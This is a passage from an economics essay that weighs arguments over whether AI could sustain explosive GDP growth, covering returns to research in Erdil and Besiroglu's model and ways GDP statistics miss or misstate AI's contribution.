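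The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Most of the extra output would probably come from AI doing ordinary work, but research could determine how soon AI can do that work.

The foundation's essay doubts that even broad automation would lead to explosive growth. Its author objects that the models have a "knife-edge", because growth fades if returns to accumulable inputs are slightly below 1 and rises toward infinity if they are slightly above. This criticism is fair for models with fixed technology but weaker against Erdil and Besiroglu's version, in which research makes up for returns below 1 as long as they exceed about 0.68.

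The author also expects the returns to research to fall toward zero as AI researchers multiply, and cites evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. But the estimate of 0.32 already includes that difficulty. Returns could still fall further after an unprecedented rise in research effort, though nobody has evidence that they would fall to zero. The author still expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically for a time, and doubts only that growth could stay at 30 percent a year for long.

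### Progress that GDP misses

Some benefits of faster invention might never appear in GDP. If a $100 pill replaced a $100,000 cancer treatment, patients would be better off, but spending on cancer would fall. Statisticians would record a gain only if they counted the pill as a better version of the old treatment. Korinek and colleagues note that GDP also largely excludes AI's help with unpaid work at home.

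According to the foundation's essay, someone with a convincing virtual world could enjoy a thousand cars for the price of the electricity, so well-being could rise while the production of real cars fell. Even without such technology, people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. Rich people may spend more on status, such as a house in the best street, without making society as a whole better off.

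Current statistics can also misstate AI's contribution to growth. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that GDP counts spending on data centres immediately, which can overstate AI's immediate contribution, but misses some of its wider effects on productivity. Companies also often record the cost of training a model as an everyday expense rather than an investment, so GDP does not count it as a lasting asset.

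Errors in measuring GDP could hide a large improvement in people's lives, but they are a weak defence of a forecast specifically of 30 percent GDP growth. Direct measures such as survival rates for each cancer, crop yields per hectare and the cost of a unit of energy would show more clearly whether invention had sped up.
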